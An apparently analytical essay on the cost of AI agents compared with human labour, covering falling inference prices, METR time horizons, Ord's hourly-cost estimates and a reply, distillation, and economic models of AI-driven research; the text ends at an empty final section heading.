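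Greenblatt agrees that human cost isn't fundamental. He uses it because it reflects economic usefulness, and it is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between an agent and a person, even if different tasks are difficult for each. Human time is less reliable for forecasting, because a constant ratio of agent to human cost on well-specified programming tasks may not hold for a project where much of the work is finding out what the client needs. An agent that doesn't know those needs could use many tokens on approaches that an experienced employee would rule out immediately.

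### Beyond the levelling-off

A constant cost ratio on the tasks a model can do doesn't show what longer tasks would cost. According to METR's July note, a single ratio describes a model at every level of performance only if its curve of performance against cost has the same shape as the human curve and differs by a constant factor in cost. If the agent's curve flattens sooner, the ratio changes with the level of performance. The note suggests that agents' curves do flatten sooner on most tasks today, though this could change.

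*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, where solutions can always get better, agents improved quickly at first and then slowed down, until one long session did worse than separate attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions improved faster as they put in more effort. So an agent could cost far less than a person for a decent solution but far more for an excellent one.

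For Greenblatt's argument to hold over time, each new generation has to push the levelling-off further out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared successive models at large budgets. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five, but they used significantly fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve on only four. In Greenblatt's terms, this looks more like a longer first stretch than a general fall in cost. But the paper measured difficulty by how often models succeeded, not by how long the tasks take people. Some of the newly solved tasks may therefore be long projects at the old cost ratio, while others may be short problems that models solve only by spending far more than before.

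## The case that high costs are temporary

A result that is very expensive when a model first achieves it may be cheap a year or two later. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI thinks Ord gives this too little weight. He agrees that harder tasks usually take more tokens, which users pay for every time, but he argues that the price of any given result falls so fast that the high cost need not last. Ord studied what agents cost on METR's tasks, using only models that were the best available at their release. Denain objects that such data can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes afterwards.

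His main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% at its high effort setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million tokens at its low setting. Token use fell about ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens cost more.

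A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a fall by a factor of about 5.2 in a year. Denain estimates very roughly that, overall, the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so the 5.2 figure is near the bottom of his range. At those rates, if a job costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

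### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

An earlier estimate showed prices falling much faster. With data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the science test, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents per million.

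These figures don't account for how many tokens each model uses. If the price per token falls 40-fold but a reasoning model uses ten times as many tokens, the bill falls only fourfold. Denain considers the figures weak evidence for this reason, and because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead measured the total cost of running each model on a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the lowest market price at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

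| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The first two results fit Denain's estimate well. The third is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. This result comes from the benchmark most like the long tasks that agents do, so the best evidence for rapidly falling costs comes from questions that a model can answer in one go.

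The rate also varied with performance. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This supports Denain's case, because the cost of the newest and most expensive abilities matters most. But it may also mean that prices fall quickly at first and then more slowly. At 1.7-fold a year, a tenfold reduction takes more than four years.

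A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* gave a faster estimate, that a given level of intelligence became 10 to 100 times cheaper within 6 to 18 months. The slow end of that range, a tenfold drop in price over 18 months, is equivalent to about a 4.6-fold drop per year.

### What makes the same result cheaper

Smaller models can now do what only larger ones could do before. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses, so a 7-billion-parameter model costs about a tenth as much to run as a 70-billion-parameter one. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered much of the best value among open models at medium and high budgets, though they were also often newer. Denain expects models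 to stop shrinking at some point, because below a certain size a model probably can't be a good general agent, however good its training.

One way to make a small model so capable is distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger or more expensively run model. The strong model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the small model learns to imitate it. Denain himself notes that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle. He suggests that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to other work, though he gives no figure for this. A buyer whose tasks look nothing like a benchmark may have to keep paying for the larger model.

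Better serving software lets the same chips produce more tokens. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods compress the stored results of processing earlier text or move them to cheaper memory. For agents, which repeatedly process the same history, SemiAnalysis describes software that sends each request to the machine that already holds the results for that history.

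Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Denain cites Anthropic, which made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI raised its price per million output tokens by 40% with GPT-5.2, from $10 to $14. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the company said that complex tasks should still cost less in total because the model needed fewer tokens. That would require at least 29% fewer tokens.

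Making a model larger doesn't seem to shorten its reasoning. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters on simple problems, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. The larger models could handle much longer problems. The typical length of list a model could add rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. But when the models got a problem right, the larger ones used about as many tokens as the smaller ones, and each token from a larger model costs more to produce.

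This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks. All five models had learned from the outputs of one larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have copied the length of its reasoning. Laber and colleagues also compared only different sizes of model within one family, whereas GPT-5.2's saving on FrontierMath came from a newer generation of model. Their result gives reason to doubt that increasing a model's size will shorten its reasoning by itself, but it doesn't rule out that better training could.

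Hardware contributes less to falling costs than the other causes combined. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025, each dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance every year. At that rate, chips alone would take almost six years to cut the cost of a task by 90%. The gains were also uneven, with performance per dollar rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

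Growth in peak chip performance may understate the gains for agents, whose speed also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. These figures measure what the chips can do, so customers' prices may not have fallen by as much.

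Some of the fall in prices comes from competition. Anyone can offer an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treated the fall in open models' prices as mostly due to technical progress, and divided it by the improvement in hardware to estimate the part due to better models and software. The additional fall in overall prices, beyond the fall for open models, roughly indicates the effect of competition.

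| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All causes multiplied together | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Competition cannot keep lowering prices, because a company can give up its profit margin only once. Without competition, costs on both benchmarks would have fallen about 4.6-fold a year, slightly below Denain's range. Better models and software contribute the most, and they could keep lowering costs for much longer if researchers keep finding improvements.

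### The cost of o3's puzzle scores

The best-known example of a very high initial cost is a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that people would solve the puzzles for about $5 each. Even the preview's cheaper setting cost far more, but ARC Prize expected the cost to fall dramatically over the next few months and years.

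ARC Prize at first raised its estimate of what o3 cost to run. In a thread in April 2025, Ord (2025) pointed out that the figure for the cheaper setting had gone from $20 a task to $200. ARC Prize had noticed that its original estimate was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. OpenAI wasn't yet selling o3, so ARC Prize decided to use o1-pro's price until o3 had its own.

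Ord assumed that the price of the more expensive setting had also risen tenfold, from $3,000 to $30,000 a task. Ord's ten-year-old could solve one of these puzzles in about four minutes, while o3 at that setting made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 43 million words in all, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

In December 2025 ARC Prize announced, in a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. It compared this with 88% for the o3 preview at an estimated $4,500 a task, a roughly 390-fold improvement in a year. The improvement was about 2,600-fold if the preview cost $30,000 a task, and about 260-fold if it cost $3,000. Despite this large uncertainty, all three figures are far above 5 to 10 times a year.

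Nearly all of this saving came from using fewer tokens. The preview's 43 million words are about 57 million tokens. At GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $168 per million output tokens, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, over 800 times fewer. The price per token seems to have risen, since $4,500 for 57 million tokens is $79 per million. OpenAI may run several attempts behind each Pro answer and recover their cost through the higher price, so computation may have fallen less than the token count did.

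The preview's cost could fall 390-fold because making a thousand attempts at a simple puzzle is wasteful. An agent that spends 57 million tokens on a week-long programming project may need most of them to read files and run tests, and a better model can't skip all of that work. The 390-fold fall is therefore weak evidence of how fast the cost of long projects will fall.

Training on similar puzzles may also have helped. Ord noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles, and developers of later models had another year to prepare for the test. Still, o3-mini impressed him. It used about a thousandth of the compute that o3 did, and it performed clearly better than he would have expected at that cost from earlier models' results.

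### Why record scores keep getting more expensive

By the time o3's old score had become cheap to match, OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.2's results on a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. More generally, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching any fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

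Suppose the best available performance costs $10 a task at first and that this cost rises fourfold each year, while the cost of any level already reached falls by 80% a year.

| Level of performance | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Cost in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of year 0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Record of year 1 | – | $40 | $8 | $1.60 |
| Record of year 2 | – | – | $160 | $32 |
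| Record of year 3 | – | – | – | $640 |

Every level of performance becomes cheap, as Denain says. A buyer who always uses year-old performance pays less than one at the frontier, but the bill rises just as fast, from $2 to $8 to $32.

A buyer can also keep the budget at $10 and accept slower progress. If the frontier's cost rises by a factor f each year and the cost of a fixed level falls by a factor d, the buyer advances at this fraction of the frontier's pace:

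log(d) / (log(d) + log(f))

The result is 54% with the numbers in the table. Across the ranges that Gundlach and colleagues report, it varies from 36% (d = 5, f = 18) to 68% (d = 10, f = 3). So if buyers refused to increase their spending any further, progress would slow substantially but not stop.

Gundlach and colleagues also directly estimated the effect of a fixed budget. Among the good-value models, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. Cost mattered less on SWE-bench Verified and the maths test, where record scores rose 12% and 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores, compared with 48% faster on GPQA.

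Ord found that 92% of one reasoning model's gain on the same maths test came from longer reasoning. This finding and the maths result above can both be true if the extra tokens soon became cheap enough to fit into the old budget. That would strongly support Denain's argument in mathematics, where developers have put great effort into RL, though the support is less clear for science questions.

How much a small budget matters in the long run depends on what the buyer wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers whose training budgets stay constant with developers whose budgets grow exponentially. Both groups benefit from better chips and algorithms. The constant-budget models eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark scored out of 100, because the bigger-budget models run out of room to improve. If the measure has no limit, the gap usually persists unless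 returns to compute are extremely small.

They give the example of two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each piece. Success can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be nearly as good for this engineer as an expensive one. The other wants to give the agent the longest project it can handle, so will always have a reason to pay for the most capable model.

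### Using expensive runs to train the next model

Distillation can make new abilities cheaper as well as old ones. A developer can run its best model at great expense on hard problems, keep the successful answers and train the next model to produce similar ones with less computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes this use of inference during training from its use at deployment to improve the answers customers receive. He argues that the consequences of inference scaling depend crucially on which use is more common.

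In the original version of Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord expected that rapid scaling of inference at deployment would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If running such a model costs more than hiring a person, few people can afford to use it widely. But a developer that uses the compute during training instead pays for it only once.

Suppose a model needs $100 of inference to solve each problem of a certain kind. The developer runs it on 100,000 problems for $10 million, then spends $2 million to train a new model that solves such problems for $1 each. The new model saves $99 per problem, so the developer recovers the $12 million after about 121,000 problems. Over 10 million problems, the average cost is $2.20, including the initial runs and the training.

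The developer can then repeat the process. It gives the new model $100 of inference per problem, which should be enough for harder problems than before, and uses those answers to train a third model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program searched possible moves to find better ones than its neural network would have chosen, then trained the network to choose those moves directly. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* notes that a company could do this without outsiders seeing how capable its systems had become until it released them.

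Tian and colleagues' travel-planning models, which learned to work without most of their improved harness, are a small-scale example with language models. If the method works as well for long reasoning, some of today's spending at the frontier is an investment in lower costs later. But if developers stopped paying for expensive runs, cheaper models would have fewer good examples to learn from, and the cost of a given level of capability would probably fall more slowly. The fixed-budget calculation above omits this effect, so it may overstate progress once everyone stops increasing their spending.

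A developer can collect good training examples only where it can recognise a right answer, which is easier in maths and programming than in most other work. If wrong answers pass the check, the next model will learn the mistakes. For a business plan or a piece of research, the developer may have to pay experts to judge each attempt, and a cheap model may never get the training data it needs.

Training can't remove every step. A model can learn to avoid dead ends and unnecessary checks, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that it will still have to write out long series of steps that depend on each other. An agent also has to read the files for each new task. Even after training, AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it.

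### When the loop would stall

Cheaper inference could also speed up the research that makes inference cheaper. If a company's AI systems do some of its research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled this loop to find out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers.

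The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is roughly how many times the gain doubles when total research effort doubles:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

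Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ is lower when parallel researchers duplicate more of each other's work. As technology improves, efficiency rises at a rate given by η, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls at a rate given by μ. A higher σ means extra work on one task can more easily make up for too little on another. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1.

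Lower costs and broader capabilities cannot substitute for each other. If AI gets cheaper without learning to do new tasks, the tasks humans still have to do limit how fast the overall work can go. If AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the company has to spread the same compute over more work. For example, a company with enough compute for 1,000 automated researchers can assign 100 to each of ten kinds of task, but only 50 to each if the AI can do 20 kinds.

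Tadepalli uses past data to estimate a capability return of 3.45 and an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, but this share depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved, rising from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

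Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of the cost of a fixed level of capability would help settle the question. METR's fast-growing time horizons help less, because Tadepalli uses them to estimate capability growth, which already seems fast enough. The model also leaves out the compute companies need for training and experiments. A shortage of compute for either could stop the loop even if the automated researchers were cheap to run.

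Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do include these other needs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They treat inference compute as a separate input to research, alongside human labour and compute for experiments. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been around 9%. They think it has increased recently, so it could still reach the required level.

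They also explain how the loop could produce a burst of progress and then stall. AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its results, and one of their examples is making inference more efficient. But some of these improvements can't go much further. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

A large improvement in one part of a process may also leave another part unchanged. Suppose a task costs $1, split evenly between computation that AI can learn to optimise and computation that it can't. If AI makes the first half 100 times cheaper, the task still costs 50.5 cents. Making the first half free would save only another half a cent.

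Outsiders can't yet tell how close developers are to such limits. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on inference. The amount is certainly growing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply their use by about 4,000, so the company will soon have to slow the increase or get much more work from each unit of compute.

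## Whether AI work is becoming dearer relative to human work

If the best agents cost a growing share of what people charge for the same work, hiring people will eventually be cheaper, however long METR's time horizons become. The best public data on this come from METR's test runs, and two analyses of those runs reached opposite conclusions. In December 2025, Ord found signs that the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of human work was rising, and that some models already cost about as much as people. A 2026 reply put the cost at about 3% of a human's, with no upward trend. The results differ mainly because the two analyses define the cost of a task differently.

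### Ord's hourly rates

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, set out to find what agents cost at the limit of their ability:

hourly cost = cost of a task as long as the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

The hours here are the time a human would need, as in METR's horizons, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however quickly the agent finishes. Ord had reason to suspect that this rate was rising. Over seven years, the number of parameters in models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains had offset some of the effect on cost, but nobody had published how much.

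Ord asked METR for its cost data, expecting a simple calculation. METR explained that its total spending on each model would mislead him, because it runs every model until performance plateaus, sometimes stopping just after that point and sometimes spending many times more than needed to reach it. He therefore used a chart METR had published with GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon grows as its budget per task increases.

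Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For example, one line passes through one hour for $10, two hours for $20 and four hours for $40. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that still touched the model's curve, and he called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon up to that point but less than doubles it afterwards, so the hourly cost starts to rise.

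Ord also marked a saturation point, where the curve's slope has fallen to 0.1, a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. He acknowledged that the choice of a tenth was somewhat arbitrary.

The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour at best. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). But rates were much higher near the top of the curves:

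| Model | Cheaper part of the curve | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 1.5-hour tasks |

At these rates, GPT-5 needs about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach a two-hour one, which is 24 times as much money for tasks less than three times as long. A 1.5-hour task costs $525 with o3, while a person would charge $180 and be much more likely to finish it.

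Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that rising inference spending was driving part of METR's trend. If so, the agents that companies can afford would fall further behind the ones on METR's chart.

Ord also pointed out weaknesses in his evidence. METR had estimated the prices of its OpenAI runs from the cost of o1, an expensive older model, and he suspected the true prices were several times lower. He therefore warned readers not to rely much on the finding that some models cost as much as people. He had curves for only a few models and judged the correlations by eye. In a later discussion, he said the evidence was enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

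He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, so a pattern across models may not be a trend over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and Grok 4 in 2025, yet both cost $0.40 an hour at their sweet spots.

A second METR chart, which Ord added in an appendix, measures tokens instead of dollars, so it doesn't depend on estimated prices. Longer horizons still went with higher token use, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller, which supports Ord's suspicion about the prices. The chart doesn't show that hourly costs are rising, because, as Greenblatt argues, agents would use more tokens on larger tasks even if hourly costs stayed the same.

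### The cost of runs that succeed

The 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it selected the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon, which is roughly 1 hour 35 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. It estimated each run's cost from the token count, divided this by the human cost in METR's data and took the median ratio.

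The median cost ratio for the frontier models of the time was about 3%. It had not increased from one frontier model to the next, although horizons had grown from minutes to hours. The trend was the same for narrower and wider ranges of task lengths. Ratios were also well below 100% at the models' 80% horizons, though o1 and its preview version were noticeably more expensive there.

At the human wage Ord uses, $120 an hour, an agent that costs 3% as much as a person would cost $3.60 for work that takes a person an hour. Its cost would have to rise more than 30-fold relative to wages to match the person's.

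Among successful runs, the ratio was lower on longer tasks. The author didn't conclude from this that agents become more efficient as tasks get longer. Models complete few of the longest tasks, and those are probably the ones that happen to be cheap for them. Still, the successes on long tasks, which raise a model's time horizon, weren't especially expensive relative to human work.

### How GPT-5 can look both cheap and expensive

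In the reply's data, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. By Ord's method, reaching a time horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10 per task. Both figures can be right because METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results on all tasks, so success on an eight-hour task raises the estimate even for a model that usually fails beyond two hours.

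To see how large the effect can be, suppose an agent attempts the same number of tasks at each of these lengths, and each success costs $1 per hour of task length.

| Task length | Success rate | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | $0.50 |
| 1 hour | 67% | $1 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $2 |
| 4 hours | 33% | $4 |
| 8 hours | 20% | $8 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $16 |

This agent has a horizon of two hours. If its user limits spending to $2 a task, its results on tasks of up to two hours don't change, and it still completes half of the two-hour ones. But all its successes on longer tasks become failures, so refitting the curve gives a horizon of only about 1 hour 20 minutes. The horizon returns to two hours only when the limit reaches $16. Dividing $16 by two hours gives $8 an hour, eight times the $1 an hour that each success actually cost.

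The reply reports this effect in GPT-5's results. At budgets below $1, most of the growth in the model's horizon came from tasks of under 16 minutes. Above $10, the horizon rose from about two hours towards 3.5, and most of that growth came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. (METR had revised its estimates by then, so these horizons are longer than those in Ord's chart.) Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

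When applied to the newer data, a version of Ord's method gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. This overestimate varies so much between models that it could create a false trend or hide a real one. Ord's correlation between horizon and hourly cost is therefore weak evidence that AI work is becoming more expensive.

The same calculation also shows how much the choice of prices mattered. Even by a method close to Ord's, every model in the newer data cost less than half of a $120 hourly human wage, whereas Ord put GPT-5 at $120 an hour and o3 at $350. The comparison isn't exact, because this calculation used the budget at which a model reached 95% of its full horizon instead of Ord's saturation point. But Ord was probably right to distrust his prices for the OpenAI models.

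Ord's figures are still useful for estimating how much a user must be prepared to spend on any one task to get a model's full measured horizon. They also show that a larger budget is a poor way to lengthen the horizon of a model already near its limit. But a company that gives GPT-5 only two-hour tasks doesn't have to pay for its occasional successes on twelve-hour ones.

The sweet spots are harder to interpret. According to the reply, the same problem probably inflates them, though by less. Measuring task difficulty by human completion time may also distort them. If tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2, as Fithian found, a little more spending could extend a model's horizon across most of that range. Its curve would look very steep there and then flatten, even if the agent's efficiency had not changed.

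### Paying for failures as well

The 3% figure leaves out a cost that buyers can't avoid. They pay for failed runs too, and an agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time. A better measure is the expected cost per success, the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Cunningham (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, credits this measure to Erol and colleagues, who call it the cost-of-pass. If a success costs S, a failure costs F and the success rate is p, it works out as

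expected cost per success = S + F × (1 − p) / p

At a 50% success rate, the expected cost per success is the cost of one successful run plus one failed run. At 80% it is the cost of one success plus a quarter of a failure, and at 20% it is the cost of one success plus four failures. If successful runs cost 3% of the human price and failures cost the same, the expected cost per success at the 50% horizon is 6% of the human price. If failures cost ten times as much as successes, it is 33%. Failures would have to cost about 32 times as much as successes before the agent lost its cost advantage over a person.

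Failures can cost more than successes, because a stuck agent may keep running until its budget runs out. In the reply, including failed runs raised the median cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive. The ratio barely changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

This check answers only part of the objection. It uses the median cost of all runs without dividing by the success rate, so it doesn't give the expected cost per success. A median also hides rare but very expensive failures. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $50, the median is $1 but the average is $5.90. Nobody seems to have published the expected cost per success for METR's runs. Calculating it would require each model's average cost and success rate at each task length.

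METR's token limits make extremely expensive failures less likely. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that agents had a limit of about 8 million tokens per task. He thought this made them at least ten times cheaper than a qualified person on the longer tasks, though he didn't know the exact costs. At an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, a failure that used the whole allowance would cost $40. A person charging $120 an hour would cost $240 for a two-hour task. If a success cost 3% of that and agents failed once for every success, the expected cost per success would be about $47, or 20% of the human price, even if every failure ran to the limit.

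The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 contradict. But the measure also works for a buyer who tries the agent only once and then hires a person for whatever it failed to do. If an attempt costs C and the person charges W, the average bill is

C + (1 − p) × W

This is lower than W whenever C / p is lower than W. So if the expected cost per success is below the human price, one attempt is worth making, provided failures are easy to recognise and do no damage.

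By the same formula, a buyer whose agent costs 3% as much as a person and succeeds half the time pays 53% of the human price, plus the cost of checking the work. Attempting every task with the agent accounts for 3%, and paying people to do the failed half accounts for 50%. The saving is therefore less than 47%, rather than the 97% that the cost ratio suggests. Free inference would remove only the 3%, so at this success rate, greater reliability would save the buyer far more than cheaper tokens.

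The success rate may be too high, because METR mostly uses automatic scoring. In its *Notes*, METR reports finding that project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. If half the successes at a model's horizon were also unusable, its real success rate there would fall from 50% to 25%. With attempts still costing 3% of the human price, the cost per usable success would double to 12%, and the buyer's total bill would rise from 53% to 78%. METR's time-horizon tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so these figures only illustrate how much the definition of success matters.

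### Horizons under a spending cap

The reply's strongest evidence comes from a test that doesn't depend on picking out the successes afterwards. Its author asked how long a task can be if the agent has to complete it for no more than a set fraction of the human price. This affordable horizon is the greatest length at which

P(success) × P(cost is within the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

The author estimated each probability with its own curve because longer tasks are less likely to succeed, but their successes are more likely to fall within the cap.

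With a cap of 1/32 of the human price, an agent can spend $7.50 on a task for which a person would charge $240. Even under this cap, affordable horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. Doubling times ranged only from 3.0 to 3.3 months across the three caps compared (1/4, 1/8 and 1/32) and the case with no cap, and from 2.8 to 3.1 months when an 80% success rate was required. For Claude Opus 4, the model whose calculation is shown in detail, tighter caps shortened the horizon only modestly.

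A buyer can enforce such a cap by stopping every run that reaches it, so each failure also costs at most 1/32 of the human price. At the affordable horizon, at least half the attempts succeed, so the expected cost per success is at most 1/16 of the human price, or about 6%, even if every failed run reaches the cap.

This comes close to testing Ord's wider argument, which depends on whether horizons still grow when spending can't rise. But the cap fixes only the ratio of AI cost to human cost, so the budget in dollars still rises with the length of the task. METR's trend didn't slow sharply under the strictest cap, as it would have if it depended on a rising ratio, so spending more relative to human wages can't have been the main cause of the growth in horizons on these tasks. The result doesn't show whether horizons would keep growing at a fixed $7.50 a task.

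The strictest caps exclude some models, which leaves fewer points for estimating a trend, especially at the 80% success rate. The doubling times also depend on the type of curve used, though the author tried many and kept the type that best predicted data left out of the fit. Finally, the results may understate what agents can do for $7.50, because METR told them about its own, much larger token limit, and they might have worked more economically if they had known they had only $7.50.

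The reply also concludes that larger budgets can only bring new abilities sooner. A company willing to pay 30% of the human price instead of 3% may get results that would otherwise have taken another generation of models. In this view, the spending Ord worries about comes on top of METR's trend and doesn't drive it. That follows for the range of tasks in METR's data. It may not hold for week-long projects if AISI's round figures are right, because completing one at all would already cost about half the human price.

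### Errors in the costs on both sides of the ratio

The 3% figure is a rough estimate. For most models, METR's data give only the total number of tokens in a run, without separating input from output. The reply's estimate multiplies that total by the simple average of the input and output prices, as if each run had equal numbers of input and output tokens.

But agents read far more than they write, so averaging the input and output prices overstates what a run costs. The 20-step run in the earlier example cost $2.75, but would be estimated at $7.65 using the average price. Caching would reduce the true cost further. The error may be smaller in METR's runs, because the author checked some estimates against the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

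Some of the list prices were also too high. The author took prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice Anthropic's own price. For o1-preview, the author had to use the price of o1. Such errors affect the level of the cost ratio more than its trend, unless they are consistently larger for older or newer models.

Differences between harnesses cast more doubt on the trend. METR ran its models in more than one harness and warns that this makes their costs hard to compare, and the author found no data that held the harness fixed. Liu and Han's tests showed that changing the harness can multiply one model's costs by three or four. An error of that size could hide a rise in the cost ratio from 1% to 3%, but it could not make a ratio near 100% look like 3%.

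The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. If it were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the 3% ratio could be between about 1.3% and 7%. METR's human times also leave out failed attempts. Including them lengthened the estimated horizons by 28 to 47%. If human costs rose by as much, the ratio would fall to between 2.0% and 2.3%.

AI's cost advantage is smaller for employers with experienced staff, because METR's human times come from people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code might do the same job in a third of the time, which would triple the ratio of AI cost to human cost to 9% at the same wage. Even combined, these corrections leave the median successful run costing much less than human work.

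Neither analysis counts the fall in prices after a model's release, which was Epoch AI's objection to Ord's.

### Newer models and missing data

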